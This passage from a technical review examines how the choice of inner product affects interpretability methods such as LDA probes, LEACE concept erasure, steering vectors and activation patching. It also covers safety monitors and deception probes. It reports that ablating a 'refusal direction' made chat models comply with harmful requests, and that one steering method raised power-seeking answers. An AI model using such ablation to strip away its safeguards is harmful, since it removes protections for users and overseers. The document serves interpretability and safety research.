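LDA inverts an estimated covariance matrix with millions of free entries. Inversion magnifies estimation errors, particularly along directions where the sample happens to vary little. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, a sample of 16,384 activations will still give estimated variances from about 0.25 to 2.25. The inverse will then weight some directions about nine times as heavily as others, although all should be weighted equally.

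Shrinkage reduces these errors, and makes the estimate invertible when examples are fewer than dimensions, by moving it toward a multiple of the identity:

(1 − α)Σ_W + ατI, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension

The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to reduce the expected error in the covariance estimate. Sadeghi and Becker use the equivalent form w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which approaches LDA as λ falls and the difference of means as λ rises. The choice of λ therefore sets where the inner product lies between the inverse covariance and the identity. With too few examples, letting λ approach zero gives a readout that assigns the same score to every training example in a class, rather than true LDA. This readout looks perfect in training but may not work on new data.

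The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found τ of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. With λ = 1, the Llama probe would be nearly the difference of means, while the Gemma probe would have almost no shrinkage.

Another remedy is to keep only the directions of greatest variance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes the LDA correction within the top 200 principal components of a 2,304-dimensional space. It uses the correction only to measure accuracy, and traces how the model forms a concept with the uncorrected difference of means. The truncation uses PCA, so it also relies on the Euclidean inner product.

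### Tests of covariance-corrected probes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared how well several linear classifiers detect hallucinated answers. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets that pair factual and hallucinated text. They standardized each coordinate.

| Classifier | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
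| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.790 |

Correcting for covariance helped, since LDA with shrinkage closed 73 percent of the gap between the difference of means and the best classifier. But full whitening gave the worst result. On the smallest dataset, each training split had about 3,300 examples, fewer than the number of dimensions, so the estimated covariance had no ordinary inverse. Whitening also removed the extra penalty for relying on low-variance directions, many of which are mostly noise. Lee and colleagues also attribute the result to whitening amplifying this noise.

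These tests drew training and test examples from the same datasets, but safety monitors often face different data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, studied how logistic regression probes transfer across 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. For each test dataset, they trained a reference probe and computed the correlation between its scores and those of each probe trained on another dataset. This correlation is the cosine between the two readouts when the test dataset's covariance Σ defines the inner product.

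On truthfulness data in Llama-3.3-70B, this correlation explained 98 percent of the variance in AUROC, while the Euclidean cosine explained 44 percent. On general language tasks, the figures were 94 and 6 percent. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which first reported the pattern, offers an explanation. The activations it studied had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so thousands of nearly constant directions can add noise to the Euclidean cosine.

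The close fit is partly a result of how the method works, because if the reference probe separates the new classes well, its scores nearly reproduce the labels, and agreeing with it is almost the same as being accurate. The method also needs labelled data from the new distribution to train the reference probe, so it can explain a failure to transfer but cannot predict one before labels exist. The fit fell to 79 percent when the reference was a difference-of-means probe. Still, the results are strong evidence against using Euclidean cosines to judge whether two probes will behave alike.

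The inner product may matter less than the training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes, varying the fact dataset, the layer, the choice of token, and the pair of honest and deceptive instructions. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3 percent. The experiment did not vary the covariance correction, but a better inner product cannot make up for examples that contrast the wrong things.

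### Erasing a concept

Developers erase concepts to keep a classifier from using an attribute such as gender, or to test whether a model relies on a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, whatever the convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, by convexity, a predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. When those means are equal, the predictor would then give the same output for every example, which is a constant guess.

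This condition requires no inner product. For two classes, a simple way to meet it is to subtract a multiple of Δμ from each activation:

h → h − rᵀ(h − μ)Δμ, where rᵀΔμ = 1

Any readout r that satisfies the condition makes the means equal. Orthogonal projection uses a multiple of Δμ, while LEACE uses a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δμ, the LDA readout. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the filter (Σ⁻¹Δμ) and subtracts it along the pattern (Δμ). The result is an oblique projection, which generally does not move points perpendicular, in the Euclidean sense, to the plane they land on.

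In the earlier example, with the overall mean at zero, orthogonal projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). LEACE sends it to (0.9x₂, x₂), replacing the first coordinate with its best estimate from the second. If the classes are balanced, the mean squared change is 1.25 for orthogonal projection and 0.44 for LEACE.

Removing Δμ makes the class means equal, which by the theorem leaves a linear classifier with nothing to learn, whatever the data. Lee and colleagues found that removing Δμ reduced hallucination detection to an AUROC of 0.499, and took this as evidence that a single mean shift dominates the signal, but the drop would occur even if it didn't. In the two-coordinate example, removing Δμ also reduces detection to chance, although the other coordinate raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

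### Why one eraser is minimal under every norm

Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine eraser, whichever inner product M measures the change. This holds even though the formula contains Σ⁻¹, and it is easy to check in the two-class case.

Subtract the overall mean first. Any other linear eraser gives LEACE's output plus Dh for some matrix D. Both erasers send Δμ to zero, so DΔμ = 0. The mean squared change is then LEACE's own, plus the mean squared length of Dh, plus a cross term proportional to

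ΔμᵀMDΣr

Since r is a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δμ, Σr is a multiple of Δμ. Because DΔμ = 0, the cross term is then zero for every M, so the other eraser can't do better. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point on a given plane, but erasure doesn't require a particular plane, so LEACE chooses one.

Because of this result, users who want a small edit don't have to choose between Euclidean and Mahalanobis length. LEACE also commutes with any invertible change of coordinates, while orthogonal projection generally does so only for rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. But the proof requires the same M at every activation, so it does not cover the Fisher metric, which changes with the prompt. The eraser still depends on the data, because text with a different covariance gives a different r.

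The practical difference can be large. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, a method based on orthogonal projection. A model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency would have a loss of 2.90. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. A researcher who used only SAL would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech. SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean, so the choice of projection may not account for the whole difference.

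Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique ones can lengthen activations. In the example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (0.9, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer, the activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing in enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising, so the edit is no longer the smallest possible.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

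A nonlinear classifier may still recover a concept when the class means are equal, and later layers of a language model are nonlinear. Equal means can also hide differences within subgroups. Suppose that, along some direction, women score 1 higher than men among nurses and 1 lower among surgeons. With equal numbers in all four groups, the overall means agree and LEACE changes nothing, but anyone who knows the profession can still predict gender from the score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies this kind of leakage and instead requires the means to match within each category of the task.

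It also points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. For example, if one class always scores 0 and the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9. Someone testing whether an eraser worked should therefore check how the scores rank the two classes as well as the loss of a newly trained classifier.

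### Implications for safety monitors

The table separates the parts of a monitor's development and use that depend on an inner product from those that don't.

| Use | Dependence on an inner product |
|---|---|
| Scoring activations with a fixed probe and threshold | none |
| Fitting LDA without shrinkage, or unpenalized logistic regression on classes that overlap | none |
| Fitting with an L2 penalty, early stopping or shrinkage | yes |
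| Using a difference of means as a probe | yes |
| Comparing probes by cosine, or adding their weights to activations | yes |
| Erasing a concept with LEACE | none for the size of the edit, though the eraser depends on the data's covariance |

A monitor that works on representative data therefore doesn't need a geometric justification for its scores. The choice of inner product matters most when labelled examples of the dangerous behavior are scarce, because regularization then has more influence. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) scores activations by their cosine similarity to each class mean, without using a covariance matrix, and leaves LDA for future work. LDA may still be practical in this setting, because if both classes have roughly the same covariance, developers can estimate it from plentiful ordinary activations and use the rare examples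 only to estimate the dangerous class's mean.

Recomputing the covariance from new activations could also help when the data shift. In the example where the correlation changes from 0.9 to −0.9, it changes the readout to (1, 0.9) and restores the AUROC to 0.95. This requires no new labels if the monitored behavior is rare, but it works only if the difference of means has not changed.

To move a probe to a new model, Sadeghi and Becker used unlabelled text to fit a linear map M from the new model's activations to the old model's. The old readout w becomes Mᵀw, which gives each new activation the score that w would assign after the map. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model. The transfer rule uses no inner product, although the regression that fits M includes a Euclidean penalty.

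## Steering vectors and directional ablation

Steering changes activations while the model runs, so a poor choice of inner product can alter outputs that the developer meant to keep. The same mistake in a probe, which only reads activations, can at most reduce the probe's accuracy. Steering has four steps, only some of which need an inner product. The developer estimates a direction, decides how far to move activations along it, applies the change, and checks for side effects.

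### Estimating, scaling and adding a direction

The most common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), subtracts the mean activation of prompts that lack a behavior from the mean activation of prompts that show it. An older variant, ActAdd, uses a single pair of prompts. Both produce a displacement without using an inner product, unlike methods that start from PCA or from a probe's weights.

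Developers usually divide the displacement v by its Euclidean length and multiply it by a strength α. If they try many strengths and keep the one that works best, the division makes no difference, because the search covers the same multiples of v either way. The division matters when they compare two vectors at equal strength, because the inner product determines which multiples of the two vectors count as equally strong. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, set the strength as a share of each activation's length. This removes the dependence on the overall scale of the residual stream, which normalization leaves undetermined.

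Adding v to an activation requires no inner product, but the next normalization divides by the Euclidean length of the sum. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a developer adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. The sum has length 14.1, so after normalization the activation's original components are 29 percent smaller than they would be without steering. Strengthening one direction therefore weakens the others. Some newer methods avoid the change in length by rotating the activation toward v. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* examined the effects of angle and length in seven language models and found that concepts depend mainly on an activation's angle, which supports rotation. It also found that length affects how stable steering is, so two methods that shift a concept equally can still behave differently.

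The last step, checking for side effects, should use the model's outputs, because the distance an activation has moved doesn't predict side effects well.

### The refusal direction

Chat models decline many harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced this behavior to a difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions. Adding the difference made models refuse harmless requests. Removing it from every activation, an operation called directional ablation, made them comply with harmful ones. If v has Euclidean length 1, the ablation is

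h → h − (vᵀh)v

Steering adds v to the activation h, so it uses v only as a displacement. Directional ablation also uses v as a readout, because vᵀh determines how much of v to subtract. This second use relies on the Euclidean inner product to convert the displacement into a readout. As in concept erasure, a developer could instead use any readout r with rᵀv = 1, including LEACE's.

Using a different readout r doesn't make the ablation harder to deploy. For any r, the ablation multiplies h by the fixed matrix I − vrᵀ, so a developer can build it into the weights by applying I − vrᵀ to every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

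Directional ablation also sets the readout to zero for every input. If harmless prompts average 5 along v and harmful ones average 8, ablation moves harmless prompts by 5 units on average, although the class averages are only 3 units apart. Resetting the readout to the harmless average instead would move a typical harmless prompt very little.

Once researchers have found one refusal direction, they may look for others orthogonal to it and treat them as separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that orthogonal directions need not act independently, because intervening on one can change how the model uses the other. Xenos and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that draw a similar conclusion, one of them about personality traits.

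The Fisher metric H explains part of this. In the three-token example, the orthogonal displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0.85 under H, because both mostly shift probability from "queen" to "king". If two directions are orthogonal under H, the KL divergence from small steps along both is approximately the sum of the KL divergences from each step alone. Large steps can still interact. For example, if a later layer responds only when two coordinates are both high, ablating either one removes the response, and no inner product at a single point captures that interaction.

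### The least disturbing displacement

Suppose a developer wants to raise a readout q by an amount ρ, and ½δᵀMδ measures how much a displacement δ disturbs the model. The least disturbing choice is

δ* = ρ M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q)

The reason is that Mδ* is a multiple of q. Any other displacement that raises the readout by ρ has the form δ* + e, where qᵀe = 0. The cross term eᵀMδ* is then zero, so the disturbance from δ* + e equals that from δ* plus ½eᵀMe, which cannot be negative.

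Adding a probe's weights to an activation applies this rule with M = identity. The step is the shortest in Euclidean length that achieves the change, but it may not disturb the output least. Directional ablation also follows the rule, with q = v, M = identity and ρ = −vᵀh.

The difference of means fits a different M. If q is the LDA readout Σ_W⁻¹Δμ and M is the inverse covariance Σ_W⁻¹, then M⁻¹q is Δμ. CAA therefore makes the smallest change, measured by Mahalanobis length, that raises the LDA score by a given amount. Wang and colleagues, whose method FishBack sets M to the pullback Fisher metric G, describe CAA and ActAdd as assuming a Euclidean space. That description is too strong, because adding a displacement assumes no metric. They concede in their appendix that any direction that changes a concept equals M⁻¹q for some M and some readout, so the only informative comparison is how large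 a change each method needs for the same effect.

When M differs from G, the small-step cost rises. For M = identity, the ratio of the Euclidean step's cost to the minimum is

(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀq)²

In the three-token example, this ratio is 3.6 for the readout (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0). The ratio is 1 whenever q is an eigenvector of G, because G⁻¹q then points along q. Wang and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed (a + b)²/(4ab), where a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. In GPT-2 Small, b is roughly ten million times a, so the ceiling is about 2.5 million, which is too loose to be much help in predicting the gain in practice.

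When M = G, the term ½eᵀMe is close to zero if the error e in the steering direction barely affects the model's prediction, even if e has a large Euclidean length. This may explain a result in Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Braun trained CAA vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven kinds of prompts on 36 datasets about assistant behavior and personality. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they have different effects.

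Cosines were more useful within a single training set. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the mean difference. Both checks use the Euclidean inner product, but they take little compute and predicted steering reliability, which Braun measured separately.

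### Dual steering

The rule above holds for small steps, or for a metric that stays constant. At the final layer, Park and colleagues prove a version in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that holds for steps of any size. They start with a probe w and ask which activation h, among all those with wᵀh = c, gives a prediction closest to the original one at h₀. Closeness here means the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one, and its gradient with respect to h is γ̄(h) − γ̄(h₀), where γ̄ is the average unembedding vector under the prediction. At the minimum, this gradient must be parallel to w, so

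γ̄(h) = γ̄(h₀) + t w for some number t

The probe's weights should therefore be added to the average unembedding vector instead of the activation. Park and colleagues call this dual steering.

They also prove that dual steering minimizes off-target change, under two assumptions. The probe must give the exact probability of the concept at every activation, and the concept must split every counterfactual pair in the same ratio, so that if "mother" is twice as likely as "father", "aunt" is twice as likely as "uncle". Merging each pair into a single outcome gives the off-target distribution. The total KL divergence is then the sum of a concept part and the KL divergence of the off-target distribution. Because c fixes the concept part, minimizing the total also minimizes the off-target part.

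In the three-token example, the model at h = (3, 0) gives "king" a probability of 0.95, "table" 0.05 and "queen" almost nothing. Steering toward "queen" by adding multiples of the readout w = (−1, 0) moves the activation in a straight line to (−3, 0), where "queen" has probability 0.95. Halfway there, at (0, 0), all three tokens have probability one third, so "table" is seven times as likely as it was at the start. Dual steering reaches the same endpoint through (0, −1.15), where "king" and "queen" each have probability 0.48 and "table" is still at 0.05.

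The algorithm cannot add tw directly to the average, because an average of unembedding vectors can't leave the region those vectors enclose. It instead takes small steps, each time solving (H + αI)v = w, moving a fixed distance along v, and recomputing H at the new activation. This is the M⁻¹q rule with a damped Fisher metric. In the earlier case of a model that predicts only "father" and "uncle", the damped steps first make the prediction more even. Once "mother" has some probability, H reflects the difference between "father" and "mother", and the steps turn toward the intended direction. Park and colleagues set α to 0.005 and keep the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step.

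They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with three changes of verb form and a change from English to French. The contexts came from web text in which the three most likely next tokens all belonged to the concept's word pairs. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, using the caption's embedding as the activation and a collection of images in place of the vocabulary. Both methods brought the target concept's probability close to 1. As that probability rose, dual steering kept more probability on the word or image pairs and changed the off-target distribution and its ranking less.

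Individual cases resemble the toy example. As Euclidean steering moved "a photo of one cat" toward dogs, the top match was at one stage an image containing both animals. Steering a verb toward its third-person form also raised the probability of the unrelated token "to".

Euclidean steering did well in some cases, mainly when the total probability of the pairs stayed constant without any correction. This often happened when the direction was a difference of mean activations, which is already a displacement and can be added without conversion. With these directions, Euclidean steering had low off-target KL divergence for several concepts, although the ranking of off-target tokens could still shift. The main comparison plots use a difference of average unembedding vectors, which is a readout, so they test Euclidean steering where it is most likely to fail.

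The probe assumption also did not hold exactly, because steered activations usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural ones with the same probe score. The experiments involved steering only the final layer and measuring a single prediction, so they do not show how the method affects longer generated text.

### Changing only the metric

FishBack applies the same idea at earlier layers, where developers usually steer. Wang and colleagues carry a final-layer probe w back through the Jacobian to get q = Jᵀw, then solve for the damped version of G⁻¹q. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using three verb-form concepts (run⇒runs, run⇒running and run⇒ran).

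Each method had to bring the probability of the target form, relative to the base form, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At each level, the researchers measured the KL divergence over all tokens outside the concept. Without matched probabilities, a method could appear to have few side effects simply because it changed little.

The most informative baseline is an ablation that replaces G with the identity and leaves q and the rest of the procedure unchanged. Existing methods also differ from FishBack in how they find their direction, so comparisons with them can't isolate the effect of the metric. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favor FishBack.

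| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in place of G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Best of five existing methods, chosen for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The results cover four layers of GPT-2 Small but only the early and middle layers of the larger models. FishBack beat the identity version in 80, 70 and 87 percent of cases in the three models, respectively, but the metric's effect was moderate. In GPT-2 Small, using the identity raised off-target divergence by a median of about 30 percent, even though the model's metric is extremely far from Euclidean. In Llama-3-8B, the middle half of the ratios of identity to FishBack divergence ran from 0.90 to 5.13, so the correction made more than a quarter of cases worse and helped some others a great deal.

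About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the advantage nearly disappeared. The researchers ran 18 tests per layer, one for each combination of a concept and a competing method. Only 1 of the 18 remained significant in Llama-3-8B and 2 in Qwen3-8B. They attribute this to a flatter metric, since the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue was about a third of its early-layer value in Llama-3-8B and a fortieth in Qwen3-8B. GPT-2 Small showed the opposite trend, with 10 of 16 tests significant at layer 3 and all 18 at its deepest layer.

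The applied step may have contributed to the loss. Because the exact solution can make slow progress on the concept, Wang and colleagues fix the step's cosine with q at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. But in the larger models, the exact solutions had median cosines with q of 0.68 to 0.87. The applied step therefore turned further from q than the exact solution did, and the difference was greatest in the deepest layers, where the advantage vanished. Testing the exact solution would show how much this matters.

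Another weakness of the Qwen3-8B result is that the ratio of 2.45 describes a minority of the test set, because it comes from the cases that both versions reached. The identity version reached only 23 to 36 percent of the targets, depending on the layer, while FishBack reached 68 to 75 percent.

Another experiment applied the final-layer metric H at earlier layers without the Jacobian. In the larger models, the resulting direction had a median cosine of 0.90 to 0.95 with q, and its off-target change was hard to distinguish from that of the identity. In GPT-2 Small, it did worse than the identity at three of four layers. Using the final-layer metric at earlier layers therefore did not improve on the Euclidean default overall.

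Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because the theory guarantees that, for any concept, the Euclidean step changes the next-token distribution at least as much as the alternative does for the same steering effect. But the guarantee covers only the total change, and only under the quadratic approximation. It doesn't establish how large the advantage is at practical steering strengths, or whether it holds for behaviors that unfold over many tokens. Verb forms are an easy case for the method because the next token fully determines them.

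G changes with every prompt, so Picozzi averages it over a set of reference prompts to get one update that a developer can reuse. Updates learned on one set of prompts transferred to unseen prompts and had less effect on the reference prompts than Euclidean updates did. Picozzi reports up to a hundredfold reduction in off-target change across steering, editing and other applications. FishBack's medians are a better guide than this best case for steering toward a single concept.

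### Filtering out confounds with covariances

Changing the metric can't fix a direction that mixes the concept with something else. If most of the examples of a behavior concern cooking, the difference of means will include cooking, and adding it will push the model toward recipes. Xenos and colleagues' Contrastive Covariance Steering (October 2026) is meant to filter out such confounds.

The method starts from the target class's mean minus the average of all the class means. It then looks for directions along which the target class has a large spread around that average and the other classes, on average, have a small one. These are the leading eigenvectors of

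S_target − r · (average of S over the other classes)

where S is a class's mean squared spread in every direction and r sets how strongly to penalize the others. Finally, it projects the displacement onto the leading k eigenvectors, discarding the rest.

The method uses covariances, but its geometry is still Euclidean. Its eigenvectors and projection are orthogonal in the ordinary sense. It uses the data to choose which directions to keep, but unlike whitening, it doesn't rescale them. It also still adds a single vector at a single layer. The results therefore concern how to estimate a direction, and they don't compare inner products.

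Projected displacements are strong estimates. Xenos and colleagues built training sets in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one topic. The unprojected displacement had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. After projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was 0.54.

The main experiments used three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks, covering open-ended concepts, truthfulness, personality and emotion. The method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench, which covers open-ended concepts and is scored from 0 to 2, it beat CAA by 0.36 to 0.47 points. Some of the gain came from tuning k and r separately for each concept, since fixed values lowered scores by 0.14 to 0.19. Ratings by 23 people ranked the methods they compared in the same order as the automated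 judge did.

### Steering along curved paths

All the methods so far add a vector, or a series of vectors, chosen to change a readout. Another group of methods chooses the path an activation takes between two points. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop. When the activation is moved in a straight line from one day to another, it cuts across the loop, and the prediction jumps between days that aren't adjacent. Moving the activation along the loop takes the prediction through the days in order.

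The two paths are in the same layer and differ only between their shared endpoints. The researchers scored each path by how far its predictions deviated from a curve fitted to the model's normal predictions, where lower is better.

| Task | Straight path | Path along the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

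The average improvement is a factor of 2.8. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the straight path as the shortest under the identity metric, and the curved path as the shortest under a metric that makes distances longer where activations are rare. At every point, this density metric is a multiple of the identity, so it gives the same angles as the Euclidean product, and M⁻¹q is still a multiple of q. Its shortest path differs from the straight one only because the multiple changes from place to place.

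A pullback metric from the output can also change the angles. To approximate paths under this metric, the researchers searched for activations that would make the prediction follow its normal curve. These paths resembled the fitted activation curve more than straight lines did (R² of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42). The search used only leading principal components of the subspace containing the fitted curve, which probably produced some of the resemblance.

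Fitting the curve requires labelled averages and a known order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to place activations so that distances between them match distances between the model's predictions. They then pull a metric back through that network. The method needs only a list of the relevant answer tokens, not a label for each prompt. It reached the target answer on all four tasks. Its paths were more natural than the baselines' for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

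*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviors closer to safety concerns. Its method maps activations into a space of polynomial features, adds a fixed vector there, and maps the result back, so the same vector produces different displacements for different activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, the method raised the probability of choosing a power-seeking answer by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a difference of means. In Phi-3.5-mini, the figures were 15 and 3.

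Curveball had a larger effect than the difference of means in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviors. On open-ended traits such as humor and rudeness, its effect was larger in three comparisons, equal in one and smaller in four. The difference of means raised the rudeness score in Llama-3.2-1B by 86 points out of 100, while Curveball raised it by 26. These figures don't measure what else changed, and both models have at most 4 billion parameters.

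Raval and colleagues also present evidence that activation space is curved. They train autoencoders, measure the length of the shortest path between two points under a metric pulled back from the decoder, and divide it by the straight-line distance between the points' compressed codes. They treat ratios that differ from 1 as a sign of curvature. However, a decoder that only stretched the codes by a factor of three would give a ratio of 3 even in a flat space. The days-of-the-week results are better evidence, because there the straight and curved paths affect the model differently.

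### Refusal, sycophancy and simple baselines

None of these comparisons of metrics or paths tests refusal or sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Verb forms and weekdays are convenient to test because the outcome shows in a single token. Refusal often shows in the first few words of a reply, so a next-token metric may capture much of it. Sycophancy can take a whole paragraph to appear, so a metric for it would have to include effects on many later positions.

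Side effects also mean something different for refusal. With verb forms, the off-target change is in the other tokens at the same position. A developer who strengthens refusal mainly wants to avoid changing answers to harmless requests, and a metric computed on a harmful prompt doesn't measure those changes. Picozzi's averaged metric could account for them if q were taken from harmful prompts and G averaged over harmless ones. Steering along M⁻¹q would then raise refusal while disturbing ordinary answers as little as possible, at least for small steps.

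Simple methods close part of the gap. In FishBack's tests, choosing the best of five existing methods for each case reduced FishBack's advantage to between 1.25 and 1.64. That choice relied on the measured results, but a developer could do something similar by testing several vectors on the prompts that matter and keeping the one with the fewest side effects. At the final layer, steering with a difference of mean activations often preserved the off-target distribution about as well as dual steering did.

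Prompting is even simpler. On AxBench, Xenos and colleagues found that an instruction to focus on the concept scored 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.03 in Gemma-2-9B, while their method scored 0.78 and 0.84. Their method did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Its effect also lasted longer in a test of five concepts over 20 turns of conversation, where the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93 to 80 percent with steering and from 91 to 71 percent with a system prompt.

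Testing this directly for refusal would take few resources. Researchers could tune a difference of means, a probe's weights and the averaged-metric direction to the same refusal rate on harmful requests, then compare how much each changes full answers to harmless ones. FishBack's results don't predict the ranking, because steering along the readout did better than CAA relative to FishBack in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B but worse in Qwen3-8B, and the ratios comparing each method with FishBack come from different sets of cases.

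## Activation patching and interventions on subspaces

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to find out which parts of the model carry a piece of information. Copying a whole activation requires no inner product, but many recent studies copy only the part that lies along a chosen direction or subspace. Their results depend on an inner product, almost always the Euclidean one.

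### Swapping a whole activation

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall the location.

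Activation patching replaces a base activation h_b with a stored source activation h_s. If a reparameterization turns these into Ah_b and Ah_s, with later layers adjusted to compensate, the patched model produces the same output as it did before the reparameterization. Researchers measure the effect of the patch in the output, usually as a change in the difference between two logits, so the measurement doesn't need an inner product either.

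Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching approximates all the results from a single gradient. If g is the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation in the base run, the estimated effect of the swap is

gᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The gradient g is a readout and the difference between the two activations is a displacement, so the estimate is the same in any coordinates. The estimate can be poor if the output responds nonlinearly between the two activations, but a different inner product would not improve it. The inner product matters only if a researcher ranks components by the length of g instead of by the estimate.

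Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed vector. Zero ablation uses the zero vector, and mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts. Neither involves lengths or angles, but both depend on a choice of origin. For the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose mean is (10, 0), mean ablation removes only the second coordinate, while zero ablation also removes the 10 that they share. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the difference between the two inputs. Zero can also be an arbitrary reference point. In a model with bias terms, moving a constant from an attention layer's output bias into the output of one of its heads doesn't change the function the model computes, but it does change the effect of zero-ablating that head. Mean ablation avoids this problem, although its result depends on which prompts define the average.

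### Patching along a subspace

To test whether a subspace carries a concept, a researcher replaces the part of the base activation that lies along the subspace and keeps the rest. An inner product determines what counts as the rest. Let the columns of U span the subspace and let d = h_s − h_b. The patched activation is

h_b + Pd, where P = U(UᵀGU)⁻¹UᵀG

The matrix P leaves every vector in the subspace unchanged and sends every vector orthogonal to the subspace under G to zero. P doesn't depend on which basis of the subspace U contains. If the columns of U are orthonormal and G is the identity, P becomes UUᵀ, the formula that Makelov and colleagues use.

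Suppose the concept direction is (1, 1), the two activations differ by d = (2, 0), and the output equals the first coordinate. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 2.

| G | Vector added by the patch | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| identity | (1, 1) | 50% |
| diag(1, 4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 20% |
| rows (4, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | 125% |
| rows (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 4) | (−0.5, −0.5) | −25% |

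The model, inputs and concept direction are the same in every row. For a single direction u, the patch adds (rᵀd)u, where d is the difference being patched and r = Gu/(uᵀGu) is the readout. The readout determines how much of u the patch adds, and G determines the readout, as it does when a developer ablates a refusal direction. A claim that a direction accounts for half of an effect is incomplete unless it also specifies the readout.

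The choice of G makes no difference if d lies in the subspace, because then Pd = d. This is a good reason to use pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, though even their activations can differ in many directions by the middle of a network.

An output-based metric can make the test circular. With G = diag(1, ε) and a tiny ε, the patch along (1, 1) adds nearly (2, 2) and recovers almost the full effect. So does a patch along (1, 5) or (1, −3), because G gives almost no weight to the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the output. With a metric built from a single output score, almost any direction passes the test, so passing is not evidence that the model uses that direction.

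### Distributed alignment search

Researchers often don't know which subspace to test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning the subspace. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, and DAS then looks for subspaces that behave like the algorithm's variables.

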